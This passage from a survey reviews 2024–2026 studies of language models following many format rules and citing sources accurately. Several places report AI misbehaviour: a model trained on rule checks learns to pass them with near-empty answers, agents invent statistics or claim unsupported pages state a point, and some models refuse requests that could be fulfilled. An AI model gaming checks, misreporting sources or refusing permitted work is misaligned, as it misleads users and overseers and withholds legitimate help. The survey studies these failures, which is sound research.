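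The models also attended more to the rules when they failed a mathematics problem than when they solved it, especially near the end of the answer. Attending to the rules may leave less attention for the problem, or a model that is already going wrong may attend more to the rules. The researchers didn't change the attention to test which explanation is right.

Telling the model to put the correct solution before the rules made little difference. Mittal suggests moving complicated format requirements to a separate prompt, so that a model can solve the problem before formatting the answer, but didn't test this.

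### Longer answers

A long answer gives a model more chances to break a rule. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts of 5 to 500 sections, such as stories with many chapters. Some sections had to begin with a given letter, include a keyword and cover a set theme. Several models did well with 5 to 50 sections, but in the longest task, where 100 sections had such rules, no model wrote more than 40 of those sections correctly.

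Much of this failure comes from missing sections. When the researchers asked for 100 sections in a separate test without the special rules, GPT-4o mini wrote 7 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 21. Some models stopped early and others skipped to the last section. An unwritten section can't satisfy its rule, so the count of correct sections doesn't show how often the models broke rules in the sections they wrote. These models are also old by late-2026 standards.

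Attention to the instructions usually peaked when a model began a new section. In one answer from Qwen2.5-3B, attention fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the model began repeating itself. He and colleagues treat this as a correlation, not proof of the cause.

Their remedy targets the stopping and skipping. While the model writes, a program blocks the token that ends the text until the last section, and raises the logits of the next heading's tokens once a section is long enough. With a target of about 20,000 words, this produced 15,651 words on average, compared with 6,320 from LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long texts. The method ensures that the sections exist, but not that they include the right keyword or theme, and it requires control over the model's logits.

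McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested newer models on a rule that applies repeatedly. The study covered 1,650 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A configuration file required the agent to put the comment "// @tracked" at the start of every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed. The larger tasks produced about 15 to 18 functions per session.

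The odds of compliance, meaning the probability of following the rule divided by the probability of breaking it, fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. If compliance started at 90%, a steady decline at this rate would bring it to about 80% by the fifteenth function. Much of the actual decline came in the first three or four functions. The decline was detectable in only two of the three tasks with many functions.

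McMillan found this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test it. Later functions may also differ in kind from earlier ones, so position may not be the whole cause. Compliance differed by 26.2 points between two tasks with similar numbers of functions, but increasing the configuration file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them plan how to meet a rule. Results from June 2026 suggest that reasoning helps with some rules and hurts with others. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) switched reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models and four Hunyuan models, then scored only the final answers with IFEval's checkers.

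Reasoning had a small overall effect. It lowered the Qwen3 models' task-level pass rates by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while the Hunyuan models' rates either didn't change or rose by up to 3.3 points. But the result switched between pass and fail on 10% to 20% of prompts for Qwen3 and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan. Some of these switches would probably occur with any small change to the prompt.

Reasoning helped most with rules that require counting or planning, such as writing a set number of words or starting a particular paragraph with a given word. It did harm with rules about exact form, such as using no commas, writing only in capitals or ending with an exact phrase. The table shows the change in compliance in percentage points:

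| Comparison | Counting and planning rules | Exact-form rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all answers | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3, answers of similar length | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Four Hunyuan models | +10.6 to +20.1 | −5.3 to −9.6 |

Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so they were bound to differ somewhat in Qwen3. The Hunyuan results are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed.

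Longer answers seem to explain much of the harm from reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen3's final answers were 11 to 67 words longer on average, which leaves more room for a stray comma. The loss on exact-form rules shrank from 8.5 to 1.8 points when the answers with and without reasoning differed in length by no more than 20%. That comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

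A model can also reason about a rule and still break it. For counting and planning rules, the relevance of the model's reasoning to the rule barely correlated with whether its answer complied (a correlation of about 0.02).

Xu and colleagues found larger benefits from reasoning in November 2026, using newer models and harder format rules. Reasoning raised the share of tasks on which Qwen3.5 27B met every rule from 22.3% to 37.6%, and on which Qwen3.5 9B did so from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. The rules included putting a keyword at an exact position and keeping the length within a range. Both require planning, which may be why reasoning helped more here than on IFEval.

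The gains came with much longer outputs, as the Qwen3.5 models' average rose from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Both studies varied the amount of reasoning only in open models, so they don't measure its effect in the strongest commercial ones.

Some models trained to reason were also better at completing coding tasks once rules were added. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models built on the Qwen2.5 architecture, which were trained on long examples of reasoning, had SustainScores of 82% to 92% on code, compared with 43% to 56% for ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. But OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B, which had the same kind of training, scored only 61.6%. In mathematics, the DeepSeek models did slightly worse than the ordinary ones. Telling a model to think first didn't help with mathematics either. Most of the six models tested had almost the same scores as before, and GLM-Z1-32B's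 SustainScore fell from 89.9% to 77.9%.

A program may enforce rules about exact form more reliably than longer reasoning does. It can add a missing closing phrase or convert the text to capitals after the model has finished, however hard the task is.

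## What happens as the number of constraints grows

As the number of rules in a request grows, a model becomes less likely to follow all of them. Much of this decline occurs because each added rule is another one the model can break, so even a model that follows most rules may seldom follow all of them. But in many tests, models also follow each individual rule less reliably as rules are added.

### The product rule

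Suppose a model meets each rule with probability p and its failures are independent. The probability that it meets all k rules is then

P(all k rules met) = p^k

With p = 0.95 and ten rules, this is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The table gives some other values:

| Chance of meeting each rule | 4 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

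The formula assumes that p stays the same as rules are added. In Harada and colleagues' test, 57.4% of answers met all five rules by the program's count. If failures were independent, the model met each rule 89.5% of the time, and at that rate it would meet all ten rules in 33% of answers. It met all ten in 21.3%, so each rule had probably become harder to meet.

Harada and colleagues could predict the decline from the number of rules alone. Their statistical model predicted the task-level pass rate for new combinations of rules with an error of about 10%.

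### Up to twelve rules at once

In August 2026, Vasileva published Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which tests 15 models on 36 types of rule. A program combines one to twelve rules and discards any combination whose rules can't all be met. One example asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check each response against every rule.

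Averaged over all the models, the constraint-level pass rate closely followed this formula:

constraint-level rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each extra rule reduced the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to requests with one to eight rules, and its predictions for nine to twelve rules were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight rules the formula gives 41%, but only 5.7% of answers met all eight.

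GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models. Its constraint-level rate fell from 98.4% with one rule to 80.2% with eight, and its task-level rate first dropped below half at seven rules. For 12 of the models, the task-level rate dropped below half at three rules or fewer.

Some of these failures have little to do with keeping track of rules. Most models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, and some used much of that on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on requests that were possible to fulfill were refusals.

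The models also had to put their answers between tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the programs checked the whole response, including any reasoning, and many rules failed together. This largely explains why Gemini met fewer individual rules than Llama 3.1 405B but more often met all of them at once.

### Why the average understates joint success

If models met each of eight constraints independently at the average constraint-level rate of 40.7%, they would meet all eight in 0.08% of tasks. The measured task-level rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

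Differences between models explain part of the gap. Suppose one model meets each of eight rules 90% of the time and another only 10%. Raising their 50% average to the eighth power gives a task-level rate of 0.4%. But the first model meets all eight rules in 43% of its answers and the second almost never does, so their average task-level rate is about 21.5%.

Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that figure.

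Differences between requests have the same effect. If some requests contain mostly easy rules, models will pass those requests far more often than the average pass rate per rule would lead us to expect. But mixing easy and hard rules within a request lowers the joint rate. If models pass four rules 90% of the time and four others 10% of the time, the average is again 50%, but the chance of meeting all eight is only 0.007%.

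Failures can also occur together. Vasileva measured this with φ, a correlation that is 0 when failures on two rules are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The average over 601 pairs of rules was 0.067. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule on sentence count and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

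Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, but over eight rules even a weak correlation can raise the joint rate considerably. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a standard model of correlated trials would give a joint rate of about 0.5%, six times the rate for independent failures.

### Why each rule becomes harder to meet

Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulated failures, not from interference between rules. The correlations can't fully support this, because they compare answers to requests with the same number of rules. If extra rules made all the others harder to follow, the correlations could stay near zero even as the constraint-level rate fell. That rate did fall, from about 71% with one rule to about 41% with eight.

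One likely cause is that each rule leaves less room to satisfy the others. Kutomanov designed a test that avoids this problem. Each rule requires the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules never conflict. GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, and a smaller share with more rules. The number of rules therefore seems to matter even when they are compatible, at least for this small model from 2024.

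In Vasileva's test, as constraints were added, accuracy fell twice as fast on rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, as on rules about particular letters and words. Models avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time, but met a rule never to repeat any word only 28.4% of the time. The no-repeat rule applies to every word, so a model has many chances to break it. With partial credit, the average score on that rule was 78.6%, so many answers had only a few repeats.

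The Japanese test *neoAI-InstructBench* mixes rules on form, style and content. GPT-5.2 completed 67% of the tasks. The analysis found signs that the rules interfere with each other, and format and notation may be bottlenecks.

Sometimes rules contradict each other. Vasileva included 444 impossible requests, such as avoiding the letter "e" while using the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, models included the required words 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. Users who care more about a ban than a required word may therefore need to say so.

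### Whether this is a phase transition

Vasileva calls the drop in joint success a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change at a threshold, such as water freezing. Large random logic puzzles known as k-SAT change in a similar way, going from almost always solvable to almost never solvable as the number of conditions per variable passes a critical value.

The joint rates in Vasileva's test follow a smooth curve instead:

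joint rate = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

Each extra rule reduces the joint rate to about 69% of its previous value, since e^(−0.376) is about 0.69, so the drop in percentage points is largest at the start. Vasileva sets the limit where the joint rate falls below 50%, but the rate keeps falling by the same proportion before and after that point.

"Exponential decay" would be a better name, because compliance already drops with the second and third rules. With a true threshold, a user could safely add rules up to a limit.

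### Rules spread over a conversation

The program-checked tasks in COMPLEXIF have up to three format rules, placed at different points in a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 48.4%, nearly twice the 14-model average of 25.1%. The average task-level success rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

The constraint-level rate stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, so the decline came from having to meet several rules at once. If failures were independent, models that met each rule 40.1% of the time would meet all three only 6.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues' filter for solvable tasks may explain some of the difference between that figure and the observed rate, because it probably removed many of the hardest combinations.

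Compliance didn't fall between four and ten turns, and models followed rules from the first message as often as rules from the last.

In SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations, by contrast, compliance fell. According to Kutomanov's summary, it dropped by more than 11% with one rule, more than 38% with several rules given at the start, and more than 40% when the rules were introduced one after another.

Both results may be right, because SEQUOR's conversations are at least five times as long as COMPLEXIF's. COMPLEXIF also scores only the final answer, and another model wrote the earlier ones in advance. SEQUOR scores every turn, so a model's own mistakes may remain in the conversation for it to copy, as models did with the edited answers in Robinette and colleagues' experiment.

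Replacing a rule halfway through a SEQUOR conversation restored accuracy to its initial level, although accuracy then fell faster than before. Conversation length alone therefore can't explain the decline.

Models can also have trouble finding rules scattered over many messages. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with up to 20 turns and six rules in force at once. On average, repeating all the rules at the end of the input added 22.3 percentage points to the share that models followed. COMPLEXIF shows no such problem, perhaps because it tests newer models and sets at most three rules per task.

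### Rules that apply to part of a document

Some rules cover only part of an answer. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gave models an outline and attached rules to individual sections, such as writing one section in German or mentioning a word at least three times in another. Programs checked some rules and a model judge checked the rest, looking only at the relevant section. Other tasks had no outline, and every rule applied to the whole document.

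The table shows average scores from the October 2026 paper. Each score is the weighted share of rules met, not the share of documents that met every rule.

| Model | Rules for single sections | Rules for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 71% |

The strongest models did much worse on tasks without an outline, where the rules applied to the whole document, even though those tasks had far fewer rules. GPT-5 nano did worse on tasks with an outline, probably because they had more rules. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten rules or fewer, all but one model scored significantly lower without an outline.

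These tasks also differ in other ways. Rules for the whole document apply to the same text, so they are more likely to clash, and the process that generated the tasks didn't check for contradictions. The outline may also have helped by specifying what the models should write. The result is consistent with rules being easier to follow when each applies to a different part of the document, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

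A second analysis kept the number of rules in a section fixed and added rules elsewhere in the document, using four levels of density. The section's score fell by an average of 5.5% per level for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. Rules for other sections therefore barely affected the strongest models.

A model that scores high on each rule can still produce many documents that break at least one. If a model met each of 20 rules 96% of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet all 20 in only 44% of documents.

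### Hundreds or thousands of keywords

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. Each word is a separate instruction, and the score is the share of words that appear exactly as given. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

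The decline followed three patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed almost perfect up to 150 or more required keywords, then fell more steeply. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and some smaller models dropped early and then levelled off. When many keywords were required, models mostly left words out instead of using the wrong form. It also became harder to write a sensible report. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, which left about three tokens for each keyword.

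In May 2026 the monitoring company Arize reran the test and published the results in a blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Arize first reproduced the results for three of the original models, to within 3 points with few rules and about 10 points with 500. Newer models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. According to the post, older models began dropping words at around 200 to 300 rules, while the limit for current models is closer to 2,000.

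"Tenfold" is a rough average, because the newer models began to fail anywhere from about 750 to more than 9,000 words. Some points on the curves also rest on few runs, and the whole project included only 92 calls to GPT-5.5. The blog post shows most of its results as charts, and Arize plans a formal paper that describes the method more fully.

Four of the same models took part in Constraint Saturation Evaluation, with very different results:

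| Model | Number of mixed rules at which fewer than half of answers are perfect | Keywords included in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 99% of 5,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | About half of 5,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | Nearly all, up to 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | Just over half of 2,000 |

The measures differ. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords still omits 50, so it would fail under a task-level score. The rules also differ, because a keyword needs to appear only once, anywhere in the text, and rarely conflicts with another keyword. The rerun therefore doesn't show that a model can follow 2,000 rules about length, layout and tone.

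The kinds of failure also changed. With very large numbers of constraints, Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. Claude's safety filter blocked some lists because they combined words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize removed risky words before testing Claude further.

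### Almost no perfect answers at 80 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, counted only perfect answers. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always present, covering the word count, first word, closing sentence, number of paragraphs and exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 160 answers that met every rule:

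| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

At 80 rules, the paper's table shows three perfect answers from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B. The rate of perfect answers was therefore slightly above zero for these two models, although it is given as zero for every model in the paper's July 2026 summary. No model gave a perfect answer at 120 or 160 rules.

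The product rule alone doesn't explain this collapse. If Sonnet 5 had kept following each rule as reliably as its score with ten rules implies, it would have produced perfect answers 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The added rules were mostly simple ones about words, but fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is hard.

Eliav also presented the rules as plain text, prose, a table or a formatted list, which made little consistent difference for most models. But Gemini's compliance dropped sharply when 40 or more rules were in prose or a table. In many of those cases, it output a fragment of its checks on the rules and no essay.

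Moving the rules from the developer's instructions to the user's message helped some models and hurt others. At 160 rules, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 met rose by 6.6 percentage points, while Gemini's fell by 8.7.

### The order of the rules

A keyword's position matters most in lists of intermediate length. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the keyword list by the rate in the first third. The ratio was close to one for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords, and fell for very long lists, where models missed keywords throughout.

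Vasileva's test put up to twelve rules in random order, and a rule's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in pass rates. Randomizing the order can show whether being first helps a rule, but not whether some orders work better for the whole set.

Kutomanov reviews two other studies that did find order effects. In Zeng and colleagues' study, models did better when hard rules came before easy ones. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 favoured words early in a list of required words, while Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Putting the hardest rules first is therefore worth trying, but the best order may depend on the model.

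### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested whether planning helps by telling three models to plan before they wrote. A control group had the same output limit but no instruction to plan. With eight rules, the fitted constraint-level rate was about 64% with or without the instruction. The larger output limit did help DeepSeek V4 Pro, which kept its task-level rate above half with up to four rules instead of two.

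Asking a model to check and revise its answer helped weaker models more. It raised the task-level rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7.

Another option is to generate several answers and keep one that passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

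With p = 0.30 and five attempts, this gives 83%, a gain of 53 points. In Vasileva's experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, the largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 predicted for independent attempts. The text of the five answers almost always differed, but a model that failed a request once usually failed it again.

Uneven difficulty can produce such a shortfall. If a model passes half of the requests 60% of the time and never passes the rest, its average is also 30%. Allowing five attempts raises the average to only about 49%, because retrying doesn't help with the requests it never passes.

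Retries also require a way to recognise a good answer, so they are less dependable for rules that need a judge, such as "budget only".

Enforcing some of the rules with software also raises the joint rate. If a model follows each of four rules 90% of the time, enforcing two of them this way raises the joint rate from 66% to 81%.

### Training on many rules

Small gains in reliability on each rule make a model much more likely to follow all of them. Going from 95% to 99% per rule raises the chance of meeting ten rules from 60% to 90%. Developers can train for this by rewarding responses that pass a check for each rule, but a model may then learn to pass the checks without doing the task.

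Goldstein and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy on IFTrain, Pyatkin and colleagues' training set, with a reward of 1 when an answer met every rule and close to 0 otherwise. They trained another on LIFT-Train, where most of the reward came from following rules about each section's form and content, including what the section had to discuss.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
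|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each kind of training helped most on the test that resembled it. IFTrain slightly lowered the scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which also grade content, while LIFT-Train raised them by less than one point.

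During training on IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and later to 18. Some answers that earned full marks contained little more than the required words, repeated one phrase, or consisted of empty headings. Pyatkin and colleagues had tried to limit this problem by adding a score for general quality, which the reward in this run apparently lacked. With LIFT-Train, the median answer stayed above 380 words.

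The gain of nearly 40 points on LIFT-Bench probably overstates the improvement, because the same model judge supplied part of the reward and graded the test. That judge accepted 45 of the 78 answers that humans had labeled faulty, so the trained model could have learned to produce answers the judge accepts without always following the rule.

Kutomanov reports a larger gain from AdvancedIF, which rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for meeting a whole rubric and raised its score on the AdvancedIF test by 6.7 points. That reward matches what a user with several rules needs, but a model may seldom earn it on long lists early in training, because breaking one rule reduces the reward to zero.

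## Citation rules when some sources are irrelevant

A rule such as "cite the paragraph each bullet comes from" sets four requirements. A citation must be present, have the right form, point to a source that the user allows, and lead to a passage that supports the sentence. Programs can check the first three, but checking the fourth requires reading the passage. Irrelevant sources mainly make the fourth harder to meet, because they add passages that a model can cite by mistake.

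### Four demands in one rule

In the meeting-notes answer, the laptop bullet's citation of the parking paragraph, "(para. 25)", meets every demand except support:

| Demand | Test | Result for "(para. 25)" |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the bullet have a citation? | Pass |
| Form | Does it end with "para." and a number? | Pass |
| Allowed source | Do the notes have a paragraph 25? | Pass |
| Support | Does paragraph 25 contain the decision about laptops? | Fail |

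A citation can also be useful even if its format is wrong. A reader could find the right paragraph from "(52)", but a format checker would reject it.

Small models sometimes break even the simpler citation rules. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Between 70% and 91% of its answers followed this rule throughout, depending on the question set. Compliance was lowest on the set with the longest answers.

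### Citation precision and recall

Researchers often measure support with two scores from ALCE, a test introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* in 2023:

- citation recall = statements that their cited passages fully support ÷ all statements
- citation precision = citations that count as relevant ÷ all citations

A statement without a citation counts as unsupported. A citation counts as relevant only if all the statement's citations together support the statement and the citation isn't superfluous. A citation is superfluous if its passage doesn't support the statement on its own and the other citations support the statement without it.

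Suppose the first bullet of the meeting-notes answer had cited paragraph 25 as well as paragraph 14:

| Bullet | Paragraphs cited | Supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel budget | 14, 25 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Website overspend | 31 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Laptop purchases | 25 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Office move | 40 | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The office move gets full credit even though the user didn't ask for it, so these scores don't measure over-inclusion. Precision can also be too harsh, because a useful citation scores zero if the statement needs two sources and the model cites only one.

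### Choosing from a mixture of sources

In January 2026, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Cite?*, tested how irrelevant papers affect a model's choice of citations. They blanked out references in computer science papers and had models suggest titles for each blank, with the help of ten retrieved papers. A correct title earns 1 point if it is the model's top suggestion and 0.05 if it is the twentieth. The researchers then made a growing share of the retrieved papers irrelevant. These are the average scores:

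| Model | No papers | 0% irrelevant | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.092 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| CitationGenerator-30B | 0.165 | 0.303 | 0.242 | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.168 |

The models kept 72% to 89% of their score with 20% irrelevant papers, 69% to 84% with 40%, and 56% to 72% with 80%. According to the paper's text, CitationGenerator-30B, which the researchers had trained for this task, kept about 80% of its score with 40% irrelevant papers, but the scores in the paper's table give 69%.

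Most of this loss seems to come from having fewer useful papers, not from distraction. When all ten papers were irrelevant, each model scored within 8% of its score with no papers. Distraction did more harm when models had to predict a paper's whole reference list. On that task, ten irrelevant papers lowered Claude Sonnet 4's recall by 18% compared with no papers.

Medical experts found many irrelevant citations in a November 2025 audit of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, gave each model 16 retrieved passages for each of 200 questions. Only 22% of the passages supported an essential point of the reference answer. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, so about 41% of those it cited were relevant, roughly twice the share that random choice would give.

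A passage that Kim and colleagues count as irrelevant may still support the sentence that cites it, if that sentence makes a less important point. The figures therefore measure how well the models chose sources, not how often the citations lacked support. Fact-checking alone would miss most of this problem, because 95% of GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages were true.

The models also cited sources they hadn't been given. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's, and the researchers couldn't verify 77% of Llama's outside references. A rule to cite only the supplied passages would exclude all outside references, and a program could enforce that rule.

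Kim and colleagues tried to reduce irrelevant material by training a model to filter the passages and by rewriting the search queries. With 32 retrieved passages, Llama's accuracy on one set of questions was 64.8%, compared with 62.0% with ordinary retrieval and 52.8% without retrieval. They didn't measure whether the citations improved.

### Right topic, wrong page

Automatic scores for citation support depend on a model that can recognise a bad citation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, August 2026) tested whether models can do this with legal citations. Each model read a legal passage and the cited material, then decided whether the material supported the claim. To create bad citations, Verma took real ones and replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, replaced it with another case from the same document, or changed only the page number within the right case. The wrong page works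 like a hard distractor because it often concerns the same dispute.

The table shows results for five of the 14 model configurations on court opinions. The first three columns give the share of bad citations that each model caught, and the last gives the share of valid citations that it wrongly rejected.

| Model | Unrelated case | Another case from the document | Wrong page | Valid citations rejected |
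|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Across 14 configurations, the models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and between 51.5% and 82.7% in legal briefs. Some of the altered citations may be valid by chance. When legal analysts labelled a sample of citations, they agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, so the models' actual rates may be slightly higher.

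Models often accepted a page as support for a claim because the two shared a topic. In one example, GPT-5 accepted a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos as support for the claim that courts must analyse statements in context, and it quoted a supporting sentence that wasn't on the page. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page, about two-thirds of its explanations falsely said that the page expressly or explicitly stated the point. The checker's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for reading the source.

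These errors also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a checker performs as GPT-5 did on court opinions and every bad citation is a wrong page. It passes 88.4% of valid citations and 44.5% of bad ones. These are the shares it would pass for two systems:

- 50% of citations valid: 0.50 × 0.884 + 0.50 × 0.445 ≈ 66%
- 90% of citations valid: 0.90 × 0.884 + 0.10 × 0.445 ≈ 84%

A real difference of 40 points would look like one of 18 points, and the worse system would seem much better than it is.

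Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a shared topic as support. GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of valid citations, up from 11.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 36.4% of valid citations, triple its earlier share.

### Audits of research assistants

AI research assistants search the web and write long reports with citations. *ReportBench* (2025) found through manual checks that OpenAI's Deep Research had cited a web page that didn't exist. Deep Research had also cited a real paper but credited it to someone who didn't write it.

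More recent audits suggest that models more commonly cite real sources that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least about 81% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed a fact check against the cited page.

Onweller and colleagues also raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's fact-check rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while the cited pages stayed on topic. More searching brings in more text, but it can also change what a report covers. The scoring method may add to the decline, because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it. If extra searching leads to longer passages,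 more sentences could fail even if the model chooses its sources just as well.

Other audits report very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and that the best system on another benchmark scored 65% for citation quality. The audits use different tasks and grading methods, so these figures don't show whether citations are getting better or worse.

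In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of bad citations in three open multi-agent systems. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited another agent's internal notes instead of a web page. TrajectoryKit often attached invented statistics to real sources. Better record-keeping could fix the references to internal notes, but it wouldn't stop a model from inventing statistics.

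In AI-Q, the agent that writes the final report introduced 85% of the errors found. Telling this agent not to use information without citations raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing other agents' notes with extracts from the sources raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors were three to four points, so chance could explain either gain. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat stronger evidence that direct access to the sources helps.

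### Citations attached after the answer

A model can cite a passage that supports a sentence even if it didn't use the passage to write that sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. For example, a model might use what it learned in training to write that Berlin is Germany's capital, then cite a passage just because it mentions Berlin. The researchers call a citation faithful only if the cited passage was in the input, supports the statement and influenced it.

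To test for post-rationalization, researchers took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, an older 104-billion-parameter model, copied it into a passage the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

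Khan and Bhuyan showed why such figures need a comparison without the added phrase. They used passages the model had already cited for another sentence and counted citations anywhere in the answer. The model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the phrase and in every case without it, so the high rate with the phrase wasn't evidence that the phrase had attracted the citations.

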